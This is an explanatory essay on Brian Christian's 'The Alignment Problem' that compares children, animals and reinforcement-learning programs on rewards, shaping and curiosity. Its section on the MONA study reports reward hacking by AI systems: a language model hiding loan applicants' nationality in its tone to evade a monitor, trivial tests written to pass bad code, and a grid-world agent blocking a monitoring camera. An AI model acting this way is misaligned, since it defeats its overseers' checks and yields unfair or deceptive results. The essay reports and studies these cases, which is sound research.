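# Child development, shaping and animal training in Brian Christian's "The Alignment Problem"

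## The book and its comparisons

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) is a popular book about machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs improve through data or experience instead of following rules a programmer wrote in full. Christian studied computer science and philosophy at Brown University and had already written one book about communication and another, with Tom Griffiths, about decision-making. This one is about values. Christian defines the alignment problem as how to ensure that AI models "understand what we mean or intend, and, above all, do what we want". The book has three parts of three chapters each. "Prophecy" covers systems already in use and how they go wrong, such as face recognition that fails on minorities. "Agency" covers how a machine learns to act, with chapters on reinforcement, shaping and curiosity. "Normativity" covers how a machine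 might learn what people want, with chapters on imitation, inference and uncertainty.

Christian began full-time work on the book in 2016, when people worried about existential risk from AI and people worried about unfair algorithms were only starting to see a common problem. Others had already raised the alarm, and he wanted to teach general readers the technical material and report what researchers were doing about the problem. In the interview *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), he described his whole career as an inquiry into what computing teaches us about being human. An author with that question would look for resemblances between people and machines, and Christian found many.

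The comparisons are most frequent in the chapters from reinforcement to inference. Christian compares monkeys' brain cells with a learning algorithm, and pigeons with programs that play video games. He also describes infants who prefer to look at new things and infants who copy adults' facial expressions. His example for inference is a toddler of about 18 months who sees an adult fail to reach a clothes peg, works out what the adult wants, and hands it over. Engineers attempt something similar in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program observes behaviour and estimates what it was meant to achieve. Christian has since continued with the theme in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025), an essay in the journal *Daedalus* that discusses progress in alignment alongside old stories of machines as caregivers.

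### Skinner's pigeon

One of these comparisons contains most of the concepts needed for the rest. In 1943, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, tried to teach a pigeon to bowl. They were working on a wartime project to research guidance systems steered by pigeons, in a laboratory on the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill, and had spare time while they waited for government approval. General Mills sponsored the project, according to Skinner's account, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation excerpted in *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11* (2022).

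Christian tells the story in a passage that Rohin Shah reprinted in a 2020 review, *The Alignment Problem*. The experimenters built a miniature alley with a wooden ball and toy pins, and planned to feed the pigeon as soon as it swiped at the ball. When it didn't, they ran out of patience and decided to reward anything with "the slightest resemblance to a swipe", at first perhaps just a look at the ball, and then only closer and closer approximations. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball off the walls of the box. Karen Pryor writes in *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping* that Skinner had detached the switch of the automatic feeder and worked it by hand. This let him reward a look, then a touch, then a harder peck, and raise his demands as quickly as the bird met them.

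In machine learning terms, the food was a reward. For an animal or a child, a reward is food or praise; for a program, it is a number that the training process produces to score what the program did. Reinforcement learning is training in which a system tries actions and comes to prefer those that bring more reward over time. Training changes the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. The pigeon's policy on seeing a ball was at first to leave it alone, and a few minutes later to hit it. The original plan failed because the reward was sparse, or so rare that a learner acting at random almost never receives it. A bird that never swipes at the ball is never fed for swiping, so the food can't influence its behaviour. Shaping solved this problem by rewarding rough approximations of the swipe at first, and then only closer ones.

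Skinner had believed in this method for years before he tried it. According to Gail Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping*, a paper Skinner published in 1937 gave the distinct impression that he had shaped rats by hand to press a lever. He admitted some forty years later that he had not, but had been "sure it could be done". In 1951, in the article that first put the word "shaping" into print, he explained with equal confidence how to teach a dog to dance. A reporter from *LOOK* magazine tested this claim by bringing him a Dalmatian named Agnes and asking that she run up the wall. Skinner taped horizontal stripes to the wall and rewarded her for lifting her head above one stripe, then above the next. In twenty minutes she was leaping up the wall.

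Peterson thinks this was partly luck, since jumping is an almost incorrigible habit of Dalmatians, and he doubts that every breed would have jumped as high in the same time. The caveat applies to shaping in general, because a trainer can only reward what the learner already does occasionally, and that varies from animal to animal.

### The same difficulty in a program

A program that gets its reward only at the end of a long task is like the pigeon before Skinner changed the rule. Suppose a task takes ten steps, with four possible actions at each and only one of them right. A program that chooses at random will complete it about once in a million attempts (4 to the tenth power is 1,048,576), and until then every attempt scores zero, so it has nothing to learn from. If the program instead gets a reward for each correct step, it needs about four tries to find each right action and keeps the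 ones it has found, so it completes the task after about forty tries. Real tasks are messier, but this difference is why people use intermediate rewards.

Christian's example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In 2015 the AI company DeepMind announced a single program design that could learn dozens of Atari games, most to a superhuman standard, but it scored zero on this one. The player has to climb ladders, cross a conveyor belt, jump a chasm, swing on a rope and dodge an enemy before picking up a key worth the first 100 points, and a program pressing buttons at random doesn't get that far. Even when a reward arrives, the program still has to work out which of the many preceding actions earned it, a problem known as credit assignment.

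Shah concluded from the shaping chapter that rewards often "do ~nothing", and that a competent agent comes mainly from good shaping rewards or a good curriculum, meaning tasks ordered from easy to hard. This is one reader's summary, but he is well informed and the arithmetic above supports him. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, fits his reading quite well, though it looks like an exception because it learned only from games against itself and was rewarded only for winning. Every game of Go has a winner, so the reward comes late but is not rare, and an opponent that improves at the same rate as the learner provides a curriculum.

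"Shaping" does not mean exactly the same thing in animal training and machine learning. Skinner rewarded the early steps only temporarily. Once the pigeon would touch the ball, he stopped rewarding glances at it. Engineers who speak of reward shaping usually mean adding extra rewards to the main one, and these often stay in place throughout training. A learner may then be able to keep collecting them forever without finishing the task.

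### How developers train a language model

Most people now use "AI" to mean language models, whose training only partly fits these comparisons. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text, one fragment of a word at a time. This stage uses no reward, because the text already contains the correct continuation. Next, in a form of imitation learning, developers train the model to reproduce good answers written by people or by other models. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader may be a program that runs the model's code or checks its arithmetic, or another AI model following written instructions. Often it is a reward model, which developers build by asking people which of two answers they prefer and training a second model to predict the choice.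 Christian traces this method to a 2017 experiment in which people watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, which took roughly an hour, the robot could do backflips, though nobody had demonstrated one or described one to it in numbers.

Pretraining also solves much of the sparse-reward problem. An untrained network producing random fragments of words would almost never write a correct proof, so a grader could wait for one as long as Skinner's team waited for a swipe. A pretrained model sometimes writes a correct proof, which is enough to start reinforcement learning. Shah's point still holds in a changed form, since most of the groundwork is done before the first reward, but through prediction and imitation instead of Skinner's feeder switch.

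### Debt, structure and mechanism

Someone who compares a pigeon with a program may be making any of three claims. The historical claim is that engineers took the idea from psychologists, which papers, memoirs and interviews can settle. The mathematical claim is that the two cases have the same structure, so a result proved about one holds for the other, regardless of who thought of it first or what goes on inside the learner. The boldest claim is that children, animals and machines learn in the same way, and only experiments on the learners themselves can support it.

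Christian makes all three kinds of comparison. He reports a historical debt when he explains how DeepMind researchers later got a program through most of *Montezuma's Revenge*. They drew on studies of infants' taste for novelty and gave the program points for reaching images it had not seen before. He makes a mathematical comparison between a small girl who emptied her dustpan back onto the floor, to be praised for sweeping it up again, and a program that rode a virtual bicycle in circles. Both reward schemes favor progress and do not penalize undoing it. No one borrowed anything in that case, and the girl may learn quite differently from the program, but the two schemes share a loophole. Yet Christian goes straight on from the girl to "surprisingly deep parallels between humans and machines", which could refer to the structure of the schemes or to how humans and machines learn.

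Christian's best evidence that the learning itself is the same comes from dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use for signalling. From the 1970s and 1980s, researchers could record single dopamine neurons, which fired when a monkey reached into a bin and found a piece of fruit. When the monkey kept finding fruit, the burst disappeared even though the animal still wanted the food, so the signal could not simply stand for reward. It did not quite fit surprise either. Peter Dayan, who had worked on the early mathematics of reinforcement learning, and his colleagues at the Salk Institute recognised the pattern from an algorithm called temporal difference learning.

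The idea of the algorithm is to learn from a change in one's own forecast without waiting for the outcome. Christian's illustration is the weather. If on Monday you put the chance of rain on Friday at 80%, and on Tuesday at 60%, you can already correct whatever led you to Monday's figure, because the later estimate is probably the better one. Formally, the learner keeps for each situation $s$ a prediction $V(s)$ of the total reward to come, with distant rewards counting for less. When it receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new situation $s'$, it computes the prediction error

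$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. It then adds a fraction of $\delta$ to $V(s)$. Take a monkey that at first expects nothing from the bin, a piece of fruit worth 1, no further reward to follow, and a learning fraction of one tenth. The first piece produces an error of 1, and the prediction rises to 0.1. After twenty pieces the prediction is about 0.88, and the next piece produces an error of only 0.12. The fruit is as good as ever but the error has nearly gone, and so, in the recordings, had the burst of firing.

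The match is impressive, especially because nobody devised the equation to fit those recordings. It persuaded Christian that AI researchers had discovered "some of the fundamental learning mechanisms that evolution found". He fully agreed with Wiblin's suggestion that "We're not so different".

That goes further than the evidence does. The match concerns how a learner corrects its predictions. Even there the picture has become less tidy: according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, dopamine signals vary more than researchers once thought and in some settings carry more than prediction errors. People also draw on working memory and on planning when they learn from rewards, and they often need orders of magnitude fewer attempts than an artificial system does. (Christian himself allowed that there were "a lot of complicated details".)

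The equation's larger omission is that it takes the reward, $r$, as given. It works equally well whether $r$ stands for fruit, praise or points in a game, and it doesn't specify which of these a learner should find rewarding. An engineer chooses the reward for a program. The same encyclopedia describes the question of what the reward is for an animal as fundamental and often overlooked. Two creatures with identical learning rules but different rewards will behave very differently.

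Christian recounts a simulation from the early 1990s in which David Ackley and Michael Littman filled a two-dimensional world with creatures that could eat, hide from predators and reproduce. Every creature used reinforcement learning during its life, but it inherited the rewards it learned from, with random mutations, so these rewards were shaped by natural selection. After seven million time steps, most of the successful creatures had largely sensible rewards, with food good and predators bad, but also some that did not make sense. Certain creatures found food rewarding only when they approached it from particular directions. When the researchers corrected this apparent defect, the creatures became so good at eating that they "ate themselves to death". Others had inherited a liking for trees, which sheltered them from predators. The longer they lived, the better they became at staying near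 trees, until they never left them and starved. They had already reproduced by then, so natural selection did not remove the liking.

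## Parents' stories and the mathematics of reward

Ackley and Littman's creatures got their rewards through natural selection, while parents choose a child's rewards deliberately, though not always with better results. The girl who emptied her dustpan to be praised for sweeping again was the daughter of Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist and Christian's former co-author. The economist Joshua Gans offered his daughter a dollar each time she helped her younger brother use the toilet. In Christian's retelling, Gans soon discovered that she was force-feeding the boy water.

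Programs have done much the same. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the bicycle program that ended up riding in circles. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted it to learn to balance and to ride to a goal at the same time. They rewarded it for heading towards the goal but did not punish it for heading away, and it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. About half of any circle leads towards the goal, so the program earned rewards for about half of the ride, and circling was much easier than learning to ride straight. In the same decade David Andre and Astro Teller, then graduate students, built a program to play soccer and gave it a fraction of the reward for a goal each time it took possession of the ball. It learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate its paddle, which counted as taking possession many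 times a second.

Christian calls the family stories and the programs' loops "essentially identical" at the mathematical level. That is fair for the reward schemes, because in every case the learner could restore the conditions for a reward while losing little or nothing. Gans's daughter did this with water. The connection is also partly historical, since Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that reinforcement learning had recently adapted ideas from behavioural psychology for this type of problem. They took the idea of shaping from psychology but discovered the loophole themselves.

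The child and the bicycle program look less alike than their reward schemes do. In Christian's version of the story, the researchers left the program to train over a long weekend, and it rode in circles because circling had earned reward many times before. Griffiths's daughter had heard the praise once. If she emptied the dustpan to hear it again, she worked out in advance what would earn it, which the simplest reinforcement learning programs cannot do.

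### What a family story can show

The stories show that children sometimes exploit rewards this way, but not how often. People rarely retell the times when a child swept the floor, was praised and went off to do something else. Gans, who wrote a book called *Parentonomics*, was also presumably looking for incentives that misfire.

The child's motive is also a guess. Griffiths's daughter may have wanted the praise, but she may also have enjoyed sweeping or having her father watch. In *Happily Unhelpful*, a study of young children's everyday helping, over half of the parents of the youngest group named all three of praise, fun and social affiliation as reasons their child helped. These are parents' opinions, and they show how few motives one observer can rule out.

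*Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* reviews experiments on rewarding children for helping, which have had mixed results. More four- and five-year-olds helped when experimenters promised them a reward. But 20-month-olds who had been rewarded for helping later helped less, and three-year-olds who had been rewarded for sharing later shared less. Gans's dollar was a standing offer, so his daughter's enthusiasm fits the first result. Griffiths's praise came as a surprise afterwards, like the rewards in the studies where helping fell, but those results may not apply to praise.

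### Which hints are safe

Engineers wanted to keep the extra rewards, which help a learner find its way, and get rid of the loops. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of extra reward is always safe. Give every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which says roughly how promising it is. Whenever the learner moves from $s$ to $s'$, add to its ordinary reward

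$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the same discount on the future as before. This is potential-based shaping, and the theorem says that it never changes which policy is best.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the proof in a few lines of algebra. The reason is easiest to see by adding up the extra rewards along any path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ that the learner might take:

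$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\bigr]+\gamma\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\bigr]+\gamma^2\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\bigr]+\dots=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, provided $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The learner can't change its starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount, and the ranking of all policies stays the same.

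Klassen illustrates this with a miniature bicycle task. The bicycle moves along a row of positions, losing 1 point per move and earning 100 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. If each move towards the goal earns an extra 3 points, a move forward gains 2 and a move back loses 1. A round trip then gains 1 point, and enough round trips earn more than reaching the goal. If each move back also loses an extra 3 points, a round trip loses 2 points, the same as in the original task.

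Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse. For any added reward without this form, there is some environment and some original reward in which it changes the best policy. An engineer who knows nothing about the task therefore has no other safe choice, but one who knows the task may have many, because a bonus that would change the best policy in another environment can be harmless in this one. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) point out that the original proof of the converse needed an assumption about how actions lead from one state to another, and Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave strengthened the result in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022). According to the same notes, Porteus established something similar to the main theorem in 1975, under the name "transformation method".

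The theorem guarantees nothing about the speed of learning. A poor choice of $\Phi$ can slow the learner down a lot, although it doesn't change which policy is best. Even a good choice may not help much, because its effect depends on the learner's starting estimates and the size of the task's own rewards (Müller and Kudenko, 2025). *Reward Shaping* also reports Wiewiora's 2003 result that an engineer can get the same advantages by adding the potentials to the learner's starting estimates and leaving the rewards alone. So this kind of shaping amounts to advising the learner in advance about which situations are promising, and a parent has an easier way to do that.

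### The dustpan in numbers

Christian drew a rule for parents from this work in the interview with Wiblin and Harris. He said that designers need to reward "states of the environment, not actions of the agent", and that Griffiths should have praised how clean the floor was instead of the sweeping.

A small model can test this. The floor is either clean or dirty, and it starts dirty. At each step the child can sweep a dirty floor, dump crumbs on a clean one, or leave the floor as it is. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 ($\gamma = 0.9$). The table compares a child who sweeps once and then leaves the floor clean with one who alternates between sweeping and dumping forever.

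| What earns reward | Sweep once and stop | Sweep and dump forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point per sweep | 1 | 5.26 |
| 1 point whenever the floor becomes clean | 1 | 5.26 |
| 1 point for every step that leaves the floor clean | 10 | 5.26 |
| Potential-based shaping alone (clean = 1, dirty = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 point per sweep, minus 1 per dump | 1 | 0.53 |

The dumping child scores on every other step, which comes to $1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = 1/(1-0.81)$, or about 5.26. Griffiths's daughter could earn this total from his praise. The second row shows the most natural reading of Christian's advice, in which the father comments on how clean the floor is once she has cleaned it. He is now praising a state, but his daughter's best plan is the same, because she can dirty the floor and immediately clean it again.

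Praising the state works only if the praise continues for as long as the floor stays clean. Then the child who stops after one sweep gets $1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 10$ points, and dumping loses her half the points. A program can easily receive a point at every step, but it would be odd for a father to keep praising a clean kitchen floor all afternoon.

Potential-based shaping gives 0.9 for the sweep, subtracts 1 for each dump, and subtracts 0.1 for every further step on a clean floor, since $0.9 \times 1 - 1 = -0.1$. These add up to zero under both plans, and also if the child never sweeps. By design, the shaping gives no reason to prefer any plan, so that reason has to come from the underlying reward. If that reward is a point per sweep, the totals with shaping are still 1 and 5.26, and the child still does better by dumping, because the theorem preserves the goal even when it is badly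 chosen.

The simplest repair is a penalty for dumping, which in this model must be more than 0.9 of a point. Christian stated the condition correctly when he discussed the bicycle, telling Wiblin and Harris that the designer must "symmetrically subtract" points for moving away from the goal, but he left it out when he discussed the kitchen. It is also the hardest part to apply to people. Christian himself remarked that an organisation can't exactly take back someone's salary when they make a mistake. A parent can't take back praise either, but can decline to give it a second time, and most would. The model leaves this out because its reward scheme doesn't change when someone exploits it.

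The maxim would not have helped with Gans's daughter either. Her brother actually used the toilet each time, so she would have earned the same dollars for that outcome as she did for helping.

### Praising effort

A large body of research on praise seems to support the opposite of Christian's maxim. Elizabeth Gunderson and colleagues (2013) recorded parents at home with children aged one to three. Children whose parents gave a larger share of their praise to what the child did ("you worked hard"), known as process praise, were more likely five years later to believe that people can improve their abilities. This is a correlation, and parents who praise effort probably differ in other ways. In experiments, fourth- and fifth-graders who heard process praise after a success were more likely to persist and to choose hard tasks than those praised for being clever, though one experiment found this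 only for girls.

Praise may help without naming the child's effort. Morris and Zentall (2014), in *High fives motivate*, randomly assigned 95 children aged five and six to praise for a trait, praise for effort, vague praise such as "yea", or a gesture. After a failure, the children who had heard vague praise persisted longer than those praised for a trait, as did the children praised for effort. The gestures produced the highest self-evaluations. The harm seems to come from telling children that they succeeded because they are smart, and almost any other kind of praise seems to avoid it. In the virtual reality experiment reported in *Parental praise and children's exploration*, however, praise was not always good for how children explored with their movements.

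The larger hope was that children who believe they can improve would also do better at school. Macnamara and Burgoyne (2022) pooled trials of programmes that teach this belief, called a growth mindset. In the six best studies, with 13,571 students, the effect on achievement was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. These programmes differ from a parent's praise, so the result does not refute Gunderson, but it makes it harder to argue that process praise matters because of the beliefs it produces.

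The praise studies don't really contradict Christian, because they mostly compare praise for what a child did with praise for what she is like, and they measure whether she keeps going. Christian compares praise for an action with praise for its result, and worries about whether the child will undo the result. Griffiths told his daughter roughly "You swept that really well", which is process praise of the recommended kind, and she did keep going.

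### Approving steps in advance

The other challenge comes from machine learning. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a training method that rewards a system for steps an overseer approves of. (The senior author is Rohin Shah, whose review of Christian's book strongly emphasized shaping.) They were worried about reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. They were particularly concerned with hacks that take several steps, where an early step makes a later one possible. Emptying a dustpan is a hack of this kind, since the dumping itself earns nothing.

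The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, however much later. MONA credits it only with the reward for that step:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \bigl[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\bigr]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgement of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must judge this without seeing how the action turned out, so all of the system's incentive to plan ahead comes from plans that made sense to the overseer.

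In the dustpan model, this is the same as setting $\gamma$ to 0. Both columns of the first row become 1, because later praise no longer counts and the slightest disapproval of dumping is enough to deter the child. The father can praise actions as much as he likes, but the child will no longer do anything for the sake of a later reward unless the father approves of the action now.

Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA in three settings, two of them with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model since superseded. In one of those two, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model was rewarded for correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests and bad code that passed them. The model trained with MONA got a lower training reward, but its code did better on good tests that the researchers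 had held back.

The second setting is more worrying. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern, then decided accordingly, and the monitor penalised almost nothing. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decisions, and the model did about as well as anyone could without that information.

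In the third setting, a simple grid world, a program had to push one box into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the game when it detected a box going in. The program trained in the ordinary way blocked the camera with one box and got both boxes in. The program trained with MONA pushed in one box and stopped. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed this contrast using the released data from a neural-network version of the game. Hacking occurred in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA.

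The results depend on who gives approval and how. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on outcomes, by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and scoring its decision, the hidden nationality came back. The overseer in the grid world also had perfect foresight, which no real overseer has. When Heath replaced it with a trained classifier, the best run showed no hacking but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath's runs were very short, with 1,536 training steps for that one against roughly a million in the original, so they are weak evidence of what a learned overseer could achieve with proper training.

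Even when MONA works as intended, a system trained with it will not learn brilliant strategies that its overseer can't recognise. The paper's example is AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top players first thought was a blunder. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user. In early 2025 the researchers advised against using it on the systems that existed then and recommended closer monitoring instead.

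MONA and the shaping theorem are meant for opposite situations. An engineer who trusts the main reward wants hints that don't change which policy is best, and potential-based shaping guarantees this. MONA is for someone who suspects that the policy with the highest reward is a bad one, and it changes the training objective so that the system has no incentive to find that policy. "Reward states, not actions" is decent advice in the first situation, but in the second it can be better to reward actions, because a capable system may be able to tamper with whatever measures the state, as the program with the camera did.

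### Incentives and care

A parent who discovers the water cancels the scheme. Christian acknowledged a related limit to his comparison in his 2025 essay. Parents do design incentives, but usually as a short-term tactic in service of broader aims, and he denied that care is founded on them. In basic reinforcement learning, the reward is the foundation because it is the designer's only way to tell the system what to do. He also noted that the caregiver sets the rewards in a family, whereas engineers who build a machine to look after people are asking the people in its care to set them.

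In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that people have always had an alignment problem because they have always had children, and that AI researchers should study how caregivers deal with it. Caregivers pass on the values of earlier generations. They also protect children while they experiment, so that the children can adapt those values to a changed world or reject them. A reinforcement learning program works towards a goal that someone set for it, but Gopnik considers the ability to set new goals a large part of intelligence.

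This describes parenthood better than the dustpan story does, but it is not yet a method. Gopnik writes that caregivers "somehow accomplish" all this, and she doesn't explain in the column how anyone would train a machine to resemble their children. Training machines this way would also mean building systems that may come to reject the goals people gave them, which many alignment researchers are trying to prevent. Gopnik accepts that consequence, and writes that if truly autonomous artificial agents ever emerge, people will have to care for them and help them create goals of their own.

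## Experiments on learning from reward in animals, people and language models

A trainer chooses the reward but has less control over what the learner brings to training and how it responds to the reward. Either can make a scheme that seems sound fail. Keller Breland, who had helped Skinner teach the pigeon to bowl, and his wife Marian learned this by training thousands of animals.

### The Brelands' animals

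In a passage that Shah reprinted, Christian writes that the pigeon's success persuaded the couple to leave academic psychology and try to make a living from Skinner's principles. Their friend Paul Meehl bet them $10 that they would fail, and they later framed his cheque. Their company, Animal Behavior Enterprises, trained animals for films, commercials and theme parks and became the largest of its kind in the world.

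That passage doesn't mention *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), which the couple published after training more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. In it, they described "a persistent pattern of discomforting failures". In one, they wanted a raccoon to put coins in a metal box for a display with a piggy bank. The raccoon quickly learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go. When they required two coins for each piece of food, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it never earned any food, and they gave up on the display.

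Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a bank, usually four or five for each reward. They were quick at first, but after weeks or months pig after pig began to drop the coins, root at them and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and did not get enough to eat in a day. The rooting grew stronger when the pigs were hungrier, although the Brelands had thought that the pigs might not be hungry enough. About a fifth of the chickens that were supposed to peck plastic capsules off a slide instead dragged the capsules into the cage and hammered them on the floor.

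All these animals were treating the objects roughly as their species treats food. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift". It is hard to explain with a simple theory of reward, in which an action that only delays the food should die out. A common explanation is that training linked the coin with food, so the pig began to handle the coin as food. This would explain why practice and hunger made the drift worse. Another explanation is that rooting is itself rewarding to a pig. In that case the $r$ in the learning equation includes a reward that the trainer never offered and can't withhold.

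The paper is a short collection of anecdotes with no control groups and few counts, and it describes only one raccoon. But the Brelands had strong commercial reasons to get the coins into the bank, and no reason to discredit the theory their business depended on. They blamed the failures on three hidden assumptions: that an animal arrives as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that any response can be attached about equally well to any stimulus. They kept using conditioning, and sometimes made use of the instinct. When more than half of the chickens that only had to stand on a platform began scratching at it, the Brelands added a four-note tune and exhibited them as dancers.

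In Cattle Dog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Marian Breland recalled that biologists and anthropologists welcomed the paper, but many behaviour analysts thought she and her husband were abandoning the field. She said Skinner "took it that way himself at first", but he and the couple made up.

In *Book Review: "The Alignment Problem" by Brian Christian*, the blogger lsusr complains that the chapter on reinforcement does not explain the whole art of animal training, and recommends Karen Pryor's *Don't Shoot the Dog* for that. This is a mild complaint in a very favourable review, and lsusr concedes that Christian wasn't trying to write a psychology textbook. lsusr also points out that trained dogs and dolphins work partly because they are bored, not just for treats, and that dogs like to please people. lsusr then connects boredom to Christian's chapter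 on curiosity.

### Rewards for novelty

Christian traces the novelty bonus that helped a program play *Montezuma's Revenge* to studies of babies, who look longer at things they have not seen before. Bellemare and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, could not simply count how often the program had seen each screen, because in a video game very few screens are exactly alike. They used a model that estimates how probable a screen is, given the screens so far. Call this probability $\rho$ before the model trains on the screen and $\rho'$ just afterwards. If the model were keeping a tally of $n$ sightings among $N$ screens, then $\rho = n/N$ and $\rho' = (n+1)/(N+1)$, and solving for $n$ gives

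$$n = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

Suppose seeing a screen once more raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.02. Its "pseudo-count" is then about 1, meaning the screen is nearly new. If the probability rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99. The bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the pseudo-count, so it is about ten times as large for the newer screen.

*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that the bonus achieved the best results of its time on the game when combined with a change to the learning rule. The change trained the program partly on the scores it actually went on to get.

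When the 2016 paper introduces intrinsic motivation, meaning rewards that come from the learner, not the task, it credits Schmidhuber, Oudeyer and Barto, who worked on machine learning and robotics. Any influence from the study of babies therefore looks indirect.

Many curious programs instead get a bonus equal to their error in predicting what they will see next. This works when the errors come from ignorance, because exploring removes them. It fails in front of a television showing random static, which is impossible to predict, so the program keeps getting the bonus. Burda and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point out that even a program with a perfect model of its world would seek out whatever is most random. When they put such a television in a maze, learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the programs sometimes recovered and found the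 goal. Counting screens may not avoid this problem, since each burst of static is a new image unless the model learns to treat all static as alike.

Researchers have known about the problem since 1991, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). Schmidhuber's early remedy rewarded a fall in the prediction error instead of the error itself, so static, which never becomes more predictable, gave no reward. A later method ignored anything the program couldn't influence, but it failed once the program had a remote control for the television. Its successor, random network distillation, was supposed to solve this. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), a program using random network distillation had to find a red box in a maze while carrying a television it could watch at any time. The television attracted the program more than anything else did.

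These repairs also limit the comparison with babies. Infants look longer at new things, but rarity, surprise and learning progress could each explain that preference, and they lead to very different behaviour in front of television static. Burda and colleagues also had two programs rewarded for curiosity play Pong against each other. The programs learned to keep long rallies going, which makes sense if the reward is for curiosity, although the aim of Pong is to win.

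### Reward models with a starting preference

Christian has since returned to university and run experiments of his own on how a learner's starting state affects training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked where reward models' preferences come from. Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model, so its scores may reflect that language model as well as the people whose choices it learned to predict.

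Christian and colleagues gave ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma, 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half asked about the worst thing. The models scored words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. "Agency" covers individual achievement, with words like *success* and *freedom*, and "communion" covers relationships, with words like *love* and *friends*. The Llama models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma models did when the question was about the best thing, and the pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were of medium size, about four tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43). On average, the ten top-scoring words for the Gemma models included five communion words and no agency words, while those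 for the Llama models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

Different developers had trained these models in different ways, so the team also trained its own from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. In training on about 77,000 human choices, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then levelled off without closing. In runs with different amounts of data, it took about 100,000 choices or more to reduce the gap substantially, and even that did not close the gap between either model and a third one, Qwen. The same preferences were already present in the pretrained language models, before anyone had trained them to follow instructions.

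The controlled runs used small models and tested one pair of values, mostly through one-word answers, so they don't measure how much a finished chatbot's advice would differ. Christian and colleagues infer that a chatbot trained on such scores would show the same preference.

"Reward models are not a blank slate," they conclude, much as the Brelands had concluded about animals. In both cases an earlier disposition survived training, but the cases are otherwise not very similar. The pigs got worse with practice, whereas more preference data brought the reward models closer together. A reward model also gives the reward rather than receiving it, so it is more like a trainer at Skinner's feeder switch who already slightly prefers certain tricks.

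### Praise as a message

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) examines what people expect a reward to do when they teach. Michael Littman, whose simulated creatures starved among their trees, is a co-author. A parent who praises a child may be offering something the child will want more of, or may be telling the child "that was right". An observer can distinguish the two only when the task has more than one step, because a child who wants more praise may then repeat the praised steps in a loop, like the one in Griffiths's kitchen.

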